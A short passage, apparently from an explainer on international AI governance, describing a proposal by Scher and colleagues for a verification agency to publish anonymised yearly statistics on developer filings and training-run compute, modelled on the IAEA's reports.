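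The verifier could also publish some information. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body release details to the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its duty to protect secrets. An AI agency could report each year how many developers had filed on time and how many training runs fell into each broad range of compute, without naming any company. Each developer could then check whether withholding information was still normal.
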